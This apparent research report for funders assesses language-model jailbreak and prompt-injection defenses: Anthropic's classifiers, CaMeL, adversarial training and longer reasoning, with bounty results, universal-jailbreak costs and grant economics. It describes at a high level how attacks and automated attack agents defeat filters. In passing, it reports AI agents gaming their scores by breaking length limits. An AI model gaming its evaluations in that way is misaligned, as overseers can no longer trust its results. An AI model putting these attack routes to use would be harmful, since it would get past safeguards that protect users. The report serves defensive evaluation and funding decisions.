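
Research on image classifiers supports both positions. Because the task stayed the same, researchers could measure their progress and see it slow down. Jailbreak research has no comparable record. But a fixed task could show only how well classifiers did on that task, and too many papers presented this as progress in security. The purple experiments made better use of a simple problem. They showed that training and input filters can fail even when everyone agrees on what counts as failure, so vague definitions can't be the only explanation.

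A well-chosen problem would keep the exact scoring and avoid the artificial attacker. For example, an assistant might read a user's email, including a message that contains a secret key, and be able to send replies. The attacker controls 100 words of another message, has 50 attempts, and wins if the assistant sends the key to anyone the user has not approved. The assistant must also complete ordinary tasks, including sending the key when the user asks for it. AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, already measures both attacks and useful work in similar simulated settings.

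A program can score this task without a judge. The limits on the attacker resemble those a real attacker might face, since outsiders often control only part of what an assistant reads and may get few attempts. An assistant that refuses everything would fail the ordinary tasks, and one that never sends the key would fail some of them. Everyone would test the same downloadable model, so later researchers could test it again with stronger attacks.

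Some test cases should contain a weakness that the organizers have planted or already found. Testers could then estimate d, the share of working attacks that their search finds, instead of guessing it. If a search finds only 5% of the known weaknesses, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none. Planted weaknesses may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the estimate would be rough, but most language model tests now have no estimate.

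A simple rule outside the model might solve the task by blocking any recipient the user hasn't approved. That would be a good result for a company, but researchers who want to study the model itself would have to exclude such rules or choose a task that no simple rule can solve, and say which they did.

The organizers should also keep a second, more realistic set of tests that developers can't train on. If methods that do well on the simple task don't also do better on the realistic one, researchers should replace the simple task. In 2018 the best defense for handwritten digits failed a test of this kind, in which Gilmer and colleagues repainted the backgrounds, but most researchers continued with the original task.

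## Which language model defenses have made attacks harder, and who built them?

Filters placed around a language model are the defense with the best evidence. Experts now need hours to find a general way past the best-defended systems, when ten minutes used to be enough. Restricting what an AI agent may do can block many prompt injections, but the agent then completes fewer tasks. Training a model on attacks and giving it more time to reason also help, but less reliably. Companies built most of the defenses in use, and government and nonprofit testers supplied most of the independent measurements.

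### How Anthropic's filters work

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed account of such filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The developers start with a constitution, a list in plain English of what the filters should allow and block. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes questions on every item, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords these examples, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. Another program uses a language model to invent new attacks. The developers add harmless conversations supplied by contractors so that the filters learn not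 to block ordinary questions.

They then train two language models on this material. The input filter checks the user's message. The output filter checks the reply as the chatbot writes it, and after each token (a word or part of a word) it estimates how likely the finished reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the reply stops. Waiting for the complete reply would give the filter more text to judge, but users would have to wait longer to see the reply.

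This method lets developers respond quickly to a new danger by adding it to the list, generating new examples and retraining the filters, without waiting to collect real attacks.

### What thousands of hours of attacks found

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. It chose this target because someone trying to make a weapon needs many correct answers and may not be able to recognize a wrong one. If a project has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%, assuming the chances are independent. Sharma and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this calculation, which they describe as illustrative. The calculation leaves out whatever the attacker already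 knows or can find elsewhere.

About 183 people actively attacked the prototype, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). No single method got the model to answer all ten test questions, even with half the detail an unprotected model would give. The most successful participant, using several methods, got fully detailed answers to six. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, so it was far too strict to use.

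An improved version of the filters was practical to run, raising the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and adding 23.7% to the computing the chatbot needed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. This is weaker evidence than the bounty program, because these attacks were prepared in advance, while people can adapt theirs to a filter.

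In February 2025 Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to get a filtered chatbot to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

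The challenge was easier than a real attack because participants learned immediately from a program whether an answer was detailed enough to count. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though it would normally repair weaknesses as it found them. Still, the filters had a universal weakness that the public could find with a few thousand hours of effort.

The filters did far more than the chatbot's own safety training to stop attacks. Sharma and colleagues ran a random sample of prompts from the bounty program on several versions of the system. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with it. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%, and using both filters reduced it to 0.5%. Success was low even on the unprotected model because participants had often changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the filters.

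### A cheaper successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced Anthropic's two filters with one that reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. This made attacks harder but needed 50% more computing, so they looked for a method that used little computing to decide which conversations needed the full filter.

The final system uses a probe, a small formula applied to activations, which are numbers the chatbot already computes as it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability of harm.

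During training, the developers average z over 16 consecutive tokens so that a single odd word can't trigger an alarm. Each training example has one label for the whole conversation, but a harmful reply may begin harmlessly. The loss therefore gives the most weight to the points where the probe rates harm as most likely, so the probe can still classify a harmless opening correctly.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized public model takes about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate filter. The system sends a conversation to the full filter when the probe's score passes a threshold, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic. It then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the reply.

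The table compares the four systems that Anthropic tested. A serious weakness is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Filter's computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters (2025 design) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
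| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and filter together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% of the computing needed to run the chatbot. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the company's summary suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the version of the 2025 design in the table refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

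The gain in robustness is also uncertain, because serious weaknesses were rare. If the final system were as weak as the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The combined results for the three newer systems are stronger evidence of a gain, with eight serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the 2025 design's rate. However, the systems protected different versions of Claude, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests.

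Attackers found four universal jailbreaks in the 2025 design, after an average of 27 hours by their own reports. They found one in the single filter, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty program found one in either of the two-stage systems, and the final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. But experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks in the earlier two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a bounty program ends without a winner, a weakness may still exist but take more effort to find than the participants were willing to put in.

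### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 leading AI systems, often with the companies' cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than seven hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. A publicly known attack worked on the earlier system, but the later one required a new attack.

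The figures cover only two systems, which the institute doesn't name. The systems may come from different companies, in which case the figures would partly reflect how much each company spent on protection. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

Progress has also been uneven. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of attackers, reports that attacks took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

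More capable models are not necessarily harder to attack. In a public competition, models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into building and testing defenses.

Results from 2026 suggest that at least some companies have extended strong protection beyond biology. The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

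FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published a broader comparison in July 2026. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 guided by experts, and ran them all against each of four models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the estimated cost of finding one:

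| Model | Company | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | $278 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | over $14,200 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | over $14,200 | 0 |

FAR.AI's test serves much the same purpose as AutoAttack did for images. It runs a standard set of attacks, so it can expose a weak defense with little effort but can't show that a strong one is safe. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) acknowledges this and adds that, for some models, a skilled attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the test did. The institute's experts invent new attacks, so they could still break a model that scored perfectly on this test.

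### What the extra hours are worth

If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, increasing the time an attack takes from ten minutes to seven hours raises its cost from about $33 to $1,400. That would deter someone who was merely curious, but not a criminal group or a government. Anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can also share it, and others can then use it for free.

The measured time is also only how long one team needed. Like robust accuracy, the figure for an unchanged system can only fall as attackers improve, so it doesn't guarantee that the next team will need as long.

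The delay is still useful because a long search gives the company more chances to notice the attacker, ban the account and repair the weakness, after which the attacker has to start again. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. It also argues that strong defenses on the most capable models give governments and others time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. Delay helps little with open-weight models, because the company can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

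### Limiting what a hidden instruction can do

Some defenses against prompt injection limit the damage from undetected attacks, rather than trying to detect attacks as filters do. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, from Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Find the restaurant's address in Anna's latest email and send it to Ben." CaMeL handles the request in three steps:

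1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the address and send it to Ben.
2. A second language model, which has no power to act, reads the email and returns the address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks every action against rules set in advance.

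If Anna's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's bank statements, CaMeL won't forward them, because the program has no such step and the model that reads the email can't add one. This protection doesn't depend on how the attacker words the instruction, so it is close to a guarantee against these attacks.

The restrictions reduce what the assistant can do. On AgentDojo, the benchmark for AI agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. The first version of the paper reported 67%. CaMeL also makes the models process nearly three times as much text. Some requests, such as "do whatever Anna asks in her email", fit the design badly because no one can write the program before reading the email.

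CaMeL also does not stop several kinds of attack. Hidden text can still make the second model return a false address or a misleading summary, and the assistant will pass it on if the rules allow that. An attacker may be able to infer private information from which actions the program takes. CaMeL does not defend against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. The defense also depends on someone writing good rules, and users who must approve too many actions may stop reading them before approving.

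Progent, a simpler defense from Dawn Song's group at Berkeley and others, checks each of an agent's actions against rules about which tools the agent may use and how. Operating systems have long limited programs in a similar way. Progent can work with an existing agent without retraining the model.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training was the most successful defense for image classifiers, and researchers have adapted it to language models. The obvious version trains a model on jailbreaks, but finding strong ones is slow. Continuous adversarial training avoids searching through words by slightly changing each token's embedding, the list of numbers a language model first converts the token into.

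Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, set out the method. For a harmful request, the program uses PGD to find the change δ that makes a harmful reply most likely, while moving each token's embedding by no more than ε under the ℓ2 norm. It then adjusts the model to lower the loss

−log [ p(safe reply) / p(harmful reply) ]

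with both probabilities calculated after the change. If the attack makes the harmful reply ten times as likely as the safe one, the loss is about 2.3. If training reverses the ratio, the loss falls to −2.3. The program also trains on ordinary questions and answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. This is the min–max formula of Mądry and colleagues with embeddings in place of pixels.

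Fu and Wang also explain why training on altered embeddings might help against real messages, even though most altered embeddings don't correspond to any word. They prove that training with a larger ε lowers an upper bound on the error under attack. The proof applies to a greatly simplified model that solves linear regression problems, so it supports the method but doesn't guarantee that it works on a chatbot. They used the theory to design an improved version, tested it on six language models against six kinds of jailbreak, and report a better balance between resisting attacks and remaining useful.

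The amount of computation the attack step needs is still a problem. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight steps of PGD take about two-thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training, which alters activations deeper in the model. They reduced total computation by 29.6% on average, partly by searching for attacks on a trimmed copy of the model. However, robustness fell moderately, and the study covers language models used as classifiers, not chatbots.

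Training-based defenses have generally done poorly in independent tests. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses, including several that retrained the model to resist jailbreaks or prompt injections. In the experiments with the word "purple", adversarial training made the attacker's search much longer, but the search still succeeded. Training may therefore be worth combining with filters, but there is little evidence that it is enough alone.

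### More time to reason

Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, a January 2025 paper from OpenAI, tested whether longer reasoning makes models harder to attack. When o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned for longer, many attacks succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero, though there were important exceptions. OpenAI had not adversarially trained the models for these tasks, so the protection was a by-product of a general ability it was developing anyway.

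In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues re-examined the claim that longer reasoning makes models more robust. They found a similar benefit in smaller, publicly available models, but only when attackers had no access to the intermediate reasoning. When attackers had access, longer reasoning made the models less robust. The defense also makes every answer more expensive, because the model produces the extra reasoning whether or not anyone is attacking it.

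### Who did the work

| Defense | Who built it | What it needed | What it took from image research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | Anthropic, at its own expense | The company's own models, user traffic and paid attackers | Testing by attackers who know the design |
| CaMeL | Google and ETH Zurich | Capable existing models, with no retraining | Little in the design, but several of the researchers |
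| Continuous and latent adversarial training | Largely universities | Models with public parameters and moderate computing | The central formula and PGD |
| Longer reasoning | OpenAI, at its own expense | Reasoning models and more computing for each answer | Ways of testing, and at least one researcher |

Adversarial training, the defense that draws most on image research, has the weaker record on language models. Filters depend more on language models, which write their training examples, and on a setting that the standard image task ruled out. Anthropic told its attackers how the system was built, but they couldn't inspect the filters' parameters, whereas the people who broke image detectors could inspect theirs. The filters also had to block only a few subjects. CaMeL draws on older computer security ideas about controlling which programs may use which data.

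The people who built these defenses link them more strongly to earlier robustness research. CaMeL's developers include Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, who had all worked on image classifiers. Wojciech Zaremba, who led OpenAI's study of reasoning, was a coauthor of Szegedy's 2013 paper. Catherine Olsson, who investigated many of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants, is an author of the first Constitutional Classifiers paper.

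Only a company can test a filter on its own customers' traffic. Anthropic ran the final version of its system on a month of real conversations to measure the refusal rate. Outsiders can do some of the same work with open-weight models and WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that Anthropic used to set its thresholds. Attacking a filter costs less than building one. Anthropic paid participants about $150,000 in the bounty program and public challenge that tested its first system, less than half of a typical Open Philanthropy robustness grant. That figure excludes staff and computing costs.

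Governments have become the main independent testers. The UK AI Security Institute says its work on biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the institute has about 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) of government money. Its US counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Both bodies and FAR.AI also attacked versions of Anthropic's newer filters.

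## What return should a funder expect from each kind of grant?

A philanthropic funder can expect the most dependable return from independent re-testing and shared testing tools, and the least dependable from new training-based defenses. Very few new image defenses survived expert attacks, and companies now spend far more on training their own models to resist attacks than an ordinary grant could pay for. But one working defense may be worth more than a hundred reports of failed ones, so funders can't decide where the money should go from the record of failures alone.

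The table compares six kinds of grant. The chances of success are judgments, except in the first and third rows, where they are based on counts.

| Grant | Expected result | Chance on the image record | Would companies pay anyway? | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training-based defense | A model that is somewhat harder to attack | Low: 2 of 32 re-tested defenses held | Yes, for their own models | It resists only the attacks used in training |
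| Provable result on a restricted problem | A lasting guarantee that covers little | High for a valid proof, low for a broadly useful one | Seldom | Nobody can name a real attacker who would stay within its limits |
| Independent re-testing | A published verdict on each defense | Very high: the three main studies reached a verdict on all 32 | In part | The testers can't break a defense that others have already broken |
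| Benchmarks and tools | A test that other researchers use | Fair: a few lasted, but nobody has counted the rest | In part | Nobody outside the team uses it within a year |
| System designs that tolerate a fooled model | Less damage when an attack succeeds | Unknown: the standard image task left them out | Yes, for products they sell | The system does too little useful work, or a fooled model can still do great harm |
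| Early-career support | People who can attack systems and judge safety claims | Fair, but few careers clearly depended on a grant | They hire such people but have less reason to train them | After some months, the trainee can't break a weak defense |

### What would one working defense cost?

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose each grant costs $330,000, a typical sum for Open Philanthropy's robustness grants, and produces one new defense. If a defense has a 10% chance of surviving expert attacks, one survivor costs on average

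$330,000 / 0.10 = $3.3 million

At a 20% chance the cost falls to $1.65 million, and at 2% it rises to $16.5 million.

The evidence does not support a much narrower range. Two of the 32 image defenses survived, or 6%, but if those 32 were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 21%. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve language model defenses in 2025 and broke all of them, which is still compatible with a survival rate of up to about 22%. Both image defenses that survived were forms of adversarial training, so a defense based on a new idea probably belongs near the bottom of the range.

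Now suppose the same $330,000 pays for re-testing. If it covers thirteen defenses, as many as Tramèr and colleagues tested in their 2020 study, each test costs about $25,000. That is probably more than image defenses require, since four people completed that study in two months. Language model defenses cost more to test. Nasr and colleagues used several kinds of automated attack and ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

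The $25,000 price of a verdict and the $3.3 million price of a defense can't be compared directly because they buy different things. A working defense protects the people who use it, but a verdict that a defense fails protects people only if it changes what someone does. If a company is about to spend $1 million building a published defense into its product, and the defense has a 10% chance of working, a correct verdict has a 90% chance of saving the company that money. If nobody was going to use the defense or build on it, the verdict saves almost nothing.

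A finding that a defense works is also less reliable than a finding that it fails, because a better attack may turn up later. Suppose one of ten new defenses works, and testers expose 90% of the nine that don't. On average, 1.9 defenses will pass, and nearly half of those won't work.

Still, a funder who pays for ten defenses also has to pay for a verdict on each, or there is no way to tell which one works. At $25,000 each, the verdicts add $250,000 to the $3.3 million, or about 8%.

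Testing early could save much more than it costs. Suppose each of ten teams can build a testable version with its first $100,000. The funder pays $1 million for these versions and $250,000 to test them, then gives the remaining $230,000 only to the team whose defense survives. If every test result is correct, one survivor costs $1.48 million instead of $3.55 million. But the funder should keep some money for a second test. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to measuring a model on test data, because it has to come after the developers have finalized their design. If they then change the defense, the attackers have to adapt to the new version.

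### Which defenses will companies pay for anyway?

Companies have an obvious reason to protect their own products, and OpenAI published the largest training-based effort so far in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. It learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) against a group of defending models that were also learning. The attacker earned a reward when its hidden instruction worked, and a defender earned one when it ignored the instruction and finished the user's task. This is in effect the min–max formula of Mądry and colleagues, with a trained attacker in place of the PGD used for images.

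OpenAI then used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6. The attacker succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025. On harder attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between half and 89% of attempts, depending on the test. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

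Training the attacker took about as much computing as OpenAI had used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. A $330,000 grant can't match that scale, but it could pay for a training method that gets more robustness from the same computing, which companies might then adopt. However, OpenAI had been training its production models against earlier versions of this attacker since GPT-5.2, so a funder should assume that a company will try the obvious improvements by itself, probably within the life of a three-year grant.

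Smaller teams still report promising results. *CoDeL* (2026) trains a defending model against attacks that evolve along with it, and reports attack success rates of 8.1% and 12.4% on two sets of adaptive attacks not used in training. On the first set, the rate against Meta-SecAlign, the strongest competing defense, was 18.9%.

The rival model, Meta-SecAlign, was trained to resist prompt injection, and it was among the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke. In *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents wrote new attack programs, the best program succeeded in all 50 test cases against the largest version of the model. The attackers had the model's parameters and a simpler goal, so the 100% is not directly comparable with the 18.9%. But anyone who had seen only the lower figure would have greatly overestimated the defense. This is a reason for caution about *CoDeL*, which nobody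 outside the team seems to have re-tested yet. At about $25,000, a test would be a bargain.

A funder also has to decide in advance what counts as surviving an attack. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power, and argue that a defense doesn't provide true computational security if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day. A company might value a defense that holds for a day, since the delay gives it time to notice the attacker. Either standard is reasonable, but the funder should write one into the grant agreement, because otherwise the developers can describe almost any result as making attacks harder.

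Companies have less reason to pay for defenses that must keep working once a model's parameters are public. A grant for such defenses would displace little company money, but the odds of success are probably worse than they were for images. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, first version) discusses models meant to stay safe even if someone retrains them. Testing such a model can mean searching a space a thousand times larger than an image attacker does. Researchers have already broken several of these defenses. Company neglect is therefore a weak reason to fund work on a problem, because the companies may have judged correctly that it can't be solved.

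### What testing do companies leave undone?

Companies already support some re-testing, since several of their employees worked on the study by Nasr and colleagues, which produced the kind of result a funder would want. Against two defenses that rearrange or mark the text a model reads, a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the team's adaptive attack succeeded more than 95%.

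The field lacks routine testing of new defenses. Academics get little credit for breaking a single defense, so a new one may go untested for years until someone includes it in a larger study. Companies have little reason to test a university's defense that they don't plan to use, and some reason to keep quiet about failures in their own. A funder could pay a small team to test new defenses as they appear and publish every result, including failed attacks. The funder could check the team's work within a month or two by giving it a defense that others have already broken, without telling the team.

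Benchmarks help even people who never hear of the grant. Nasr and colleagues used AgentDojo in their study, and both sets of adaptive attacks in *CoDeL* extend it. OpenAI tested its attacker on scenarios from the 2025 public competition. Because every company can use a public benchmark for free, each would rather someone else paid for it, which is the usual argument for philanthropic funding.

But benchmarks go out of date. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition, apart from one apparent success that turned out to be a scoring error, so within a year the collection could no longer show further improvement in OpenAI's best model. If a grant pays to build a benchmark but not to renew it, the benchmark will be useful for perhaps two years.

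Keeping old defenses and attacks in working order would make testing easier for both people and AI agents. When Carlini and colleagues had agents attack the image defenses in AutoAdvExBench, no agent succeeded against any of the 16 that relied on an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. The agents kept calling functions that the old version didn't have. Maintaining this code is dull work, and universities don't promote people for it.

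### Proofs, protective designs and people

A grant for a mathematical guarantee is likely to produce a valid theorem, because other mathematicians can check the proof. But the theorem may cover too little. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes the certified radii of randomized smoothing, for example, as typically smaller than changes people can't see. For language models, a provable result is most likely to come from the narrow problems that Rando and colleagues recommend.

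Before paying for a proof, a funder can ask applicants to state the theorem they hope to prove and estimate how many real attacks fall within its limits. The share of attacks a guarantee covers matters less than whether attackers can get around it. A proof that rules out 5% of known attacks is worth little if attackers can switch to the other 95%, but it is worth a lot if that 5% is the only way to reach something valuable, such as a password. Companies such as Google and Bosch have paid for some of this work by employing people who developed the image certificates, but a guarantee with no immediate product will usually need public or philanthropic money.

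Funders cannot estimate a success rate for system designs such as CaMeL from image research, because the standard task there involved only the model. Computer security is the better guide. Its practice of giving each program only the permissions it needs has lasted for decades, even though users find it inconvenient.

These designs are also unusually easy to test, because the tester doesn't have to find an attack. The tester can replace the model's output with whatever an attacker would most want it to be, and see how much damage the rest of the system allows. If the damage is serious, the design has failed, and the funder can learn this within weeks. Companies that sell AI agents need such designs, and Google helped build CaMeL, so developing them may not require philanthropic money. Outside tests of these designs are scarcer, and so are designs for uses that bring in no revenue, such as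 research tools in which one AI system checks another.

Recent studies offer a small piece of evidence that people who receive early-career support can contribute to serious testing quite soon. The 2025 re-test and *Claudini* both list MATS, a program that trains new AI safety researchers, among their affiliations. Some of these researchers might have contributed as soon without the program.

The skills worth paying for are changing. A funder could test a trainee early on by having them break defenses like the simplified ones in AutoAdvExBench, which come from a self-study course. But AI agents can already break most of those, so a person who can only do the exercises adds little. The scarcer skills are deciding what an attacker would want and noticing when a test result is too good to be true.

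### What happens to prices when AI systems do the research?

Testing is the first kind of work that AI agents have made cheaper, because a program can check whether an attack on an image classifier worked, so an agent can keep trying without asking anyone. Carlini and colleagues report model fees of $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. At their best agent's success rate of 21% on real defenses, even the highest fee would mean less than $20 for each defense broken, compared with $25,000 for a verdict from experts.

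The comparison makes the agents look better than they are, because their failed attempts proved nothing and people had to get the code running first. If agents tried thirteen defenses before the experts did, at the same success rate they would settle about three, cutting the experts' work by less than a quarter. If they could settle 80%, the experts would be left with two or three, and settling a defense would cost about $5,000 on average.

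A year later, the agents in *Claudini* did better at a more open-ended task. They started with more than 30 published attack methods and a fixed amount of computing, and had to find a better method. Against Meta-SecAlign, their best method succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best existing method after careful tuning. Against a safety filter whose parameters OpenAI had published, their best method got 80% of 40 harmful requests through, compared with 48% for the best existing one. Tramèr and colleagues thought in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, but *Claudini* proposes that every new defense should have to withstand automated ones.

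The agents in the study mostly recombined and tuned known methods, and they did far worse without the library of earlier attacks, so public collections of attacks are now an input to automated testing. The agents also cheated, so someone with experience still has to read the results. After running out of real improvements, one agent began to exceed the length limit and search for lucky random starting points, which improved its score in development but did not help on new cases.

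Defense has not become cheaper in the same way. An agent can write a new defense as easily as a new attack, but a defense can only be scored by attacking it, so the score is only as reliable as the attacks. Better automated attackers do help a developer who can train against them, as OpenAI did, but that required control of the model and an enormous amount of computing. So far, automation has made testing cheaper for anyone with a modest budget, including criminals, but has made stronger defenses cheaper mainly for the largest companies.

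Automated testing makes re-testing a better investment today, but perhaps a worse one later. If developers can run a strong automated test for a few dollars, reviewers can insist on it, and an independent verdict on an ordinary defense will add little. Grants for expert testers would then do the most good on the small share of defenses that pass automated tests. That could still be many defenses, because agents will also make new ones easier to propose.

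### Should funders avoid problems that contain adversarial examples?

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini advises AI alignment researchers to choose problems that can be solved without also solving adversarial examples. If a problem is "a strict superset" of adversarial examples, he says, "you're going to lose".

Building a chatbot that never explains how to build a bomb, whatever anyone types, requires solving the adversarial-examples problem, because the chatbot would have to cope with every possible input. Preventing an assistant from transferring money until its owner confirms the payment on another device doesn't require solving that problem, since the restriction holds even if an attacker controls every word the assistant writes.

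The difficulty with this advice is that many plans for safe AI contain the problem without mentioning it. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate a chatbot's replies, and then train the chatbot to get high ratings from it. The chatbot's training searches for replies that the reward model rates highly, so if the reward model can be fooled, the search may well find replies that people would reject. The same applies to AI systems that judge debates between other systems or monitor them for signs of deception. If these systems can be exploited, the safety methods built around them can fail even if the rest of the method is sound.

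Greater ability does not seem to remove the weakness. KataGo plays Go better than any human, yet researchers trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Recent work with language models shows that the judges scoring attacks can be exploited too. OpenAI had to add checks to its training process so that the attacker couldn't earn rewards with attacks that broke the rules, and the agent in *Claudini* found ways to raise its score without writing a better attack.

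A good counterargument is that a reward model only has to be right about the replies the chatbot is currently giving. Developers can keep collecting human ratings of those replies and correcting the reward model before the chatbot's replies change much. A reward model that is easy to fool then requires more human labor, but it doesn't ruin the result. This argument is convincing for tasks where people can recognize a bad answer. It is much weaker for tasks that are too difficult for people to check, which are the tasks for which developers most want an AI judge.

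So Carlini's advice still stands, but the objection shows that following it takes work. A funder who accepts both points would look for methods that keep working when a judge makes mistakes. Developers could keep one check out of training entirely, so that training never pushes the main system toward fooling it. They could also use several checks that fail in different ways, or limit how far training can go before people review the results. The idea is the same as restricting what a fooled assistant may do, and it gives philanthropists a stronger reason to fund such designs than protecting commercial products does. Some robustness research would still be needed, if only to measure how easily a given judge can be fooled.

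### How far can one field's record guide a funder?

All the survival rates above come from a few studies with overlapping authors, and most concern a single task. Nasr and colleagues list similar failures elsewhere in machine learning, including defenses against tampering with training data and methods for making a model forget what it has learned. These failures make the image record look less like a fluke, but they come from the same research community, with the same habits of testing and publishing. A field's past record can also be too pessimistic a guide, as cryptography's was in 1950. After a long history of broken ciphers, cryptography produced the Advanced Encryption Standard, which governments and companies have used since 2001 and which experts still consider secure in practice.

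The image researchers' goal may also have been partly unreachable. Carlini acknowledges in his talk that defending against an attacker who knows everything about the model and can change any pixel might have been too hard. Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate that people would get only about 90% of the attacked images right partly supports him. A defense against a weaker and more realistic attacker might have a better chance than 6%. But nobody has found a natural limit on what an attacker may write to a chatbot, which makes language models harder to defend in another way.

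Philanthropic grants were a small and late part of the funding for adversarial-examples research, so the field's failures show what companies, governments and universities got for their effort. An extra grant might have done better than average if it supported work that others overlooked, or worse if the best ideas already had funding.

The most serious objection is that a few successes produce most of the value of research. Adversarial training, which took a handful of papers to develop, accounts for nearly all the lasting robustness against attack on the standard image task. Suppose a new defense has only a 2% chance of success but would be worth $100 million to the public. Its expected value is $2 million, about six times the price of a $330,000 grant, yet a funder who looked only at the failure rate would turn it down. Nobody can estimate the $100 million with any confidence, and applicants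 will be tempted to exaggerate it. But such a success is possible, and a funder who pays only for verdicts on defenses will never fund one.

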